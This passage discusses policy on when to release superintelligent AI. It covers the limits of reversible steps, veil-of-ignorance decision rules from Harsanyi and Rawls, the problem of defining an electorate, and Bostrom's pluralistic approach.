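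Reversible steps help with this, up to a point. A government can allow a limited release, watch what happens, and withdraw it, or stop a training run and restart it a month later. But the case for going step by step is weakest for the most important step, because releasing a system capable of killing everyone might be impossible to reverse. Waiting isn't fully reversible either. A health ministry that reviews a pause every six months can end it at the next review, but that won't undo the harm to people who needed the cure in the meantime.

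A fair process still needs a decision rule. One test of fairness, which Gabriel discusses, is what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are. Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average, which for the three age groups means a delay of about eight years. John Rawls used the veil to argue for prioritising the worst-off. If the worst-off are the group with the lowest chance of reaching a safe launch, the delay should be two years.

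A vote also needs an electorate. A national vote leaves out most of the people who would die in a failed launch, and who may vote has to be decided before any vote is held. In practice, existing institutions make the choice, and they were mostly designed for decisions that the next government can change. Forethought also warns that people may vote to show loyalty to their side instead of judging the question.

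Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid choosing one moral standard by asking how superintelligence should shift policy from many different starting points. They want humanity to reach its full potential eventually and progress to come soon enough to benefit people alive today. They leave the balance between those aims to each person's values, so a parliament that adopted both would still have to decide how much weight to give each.
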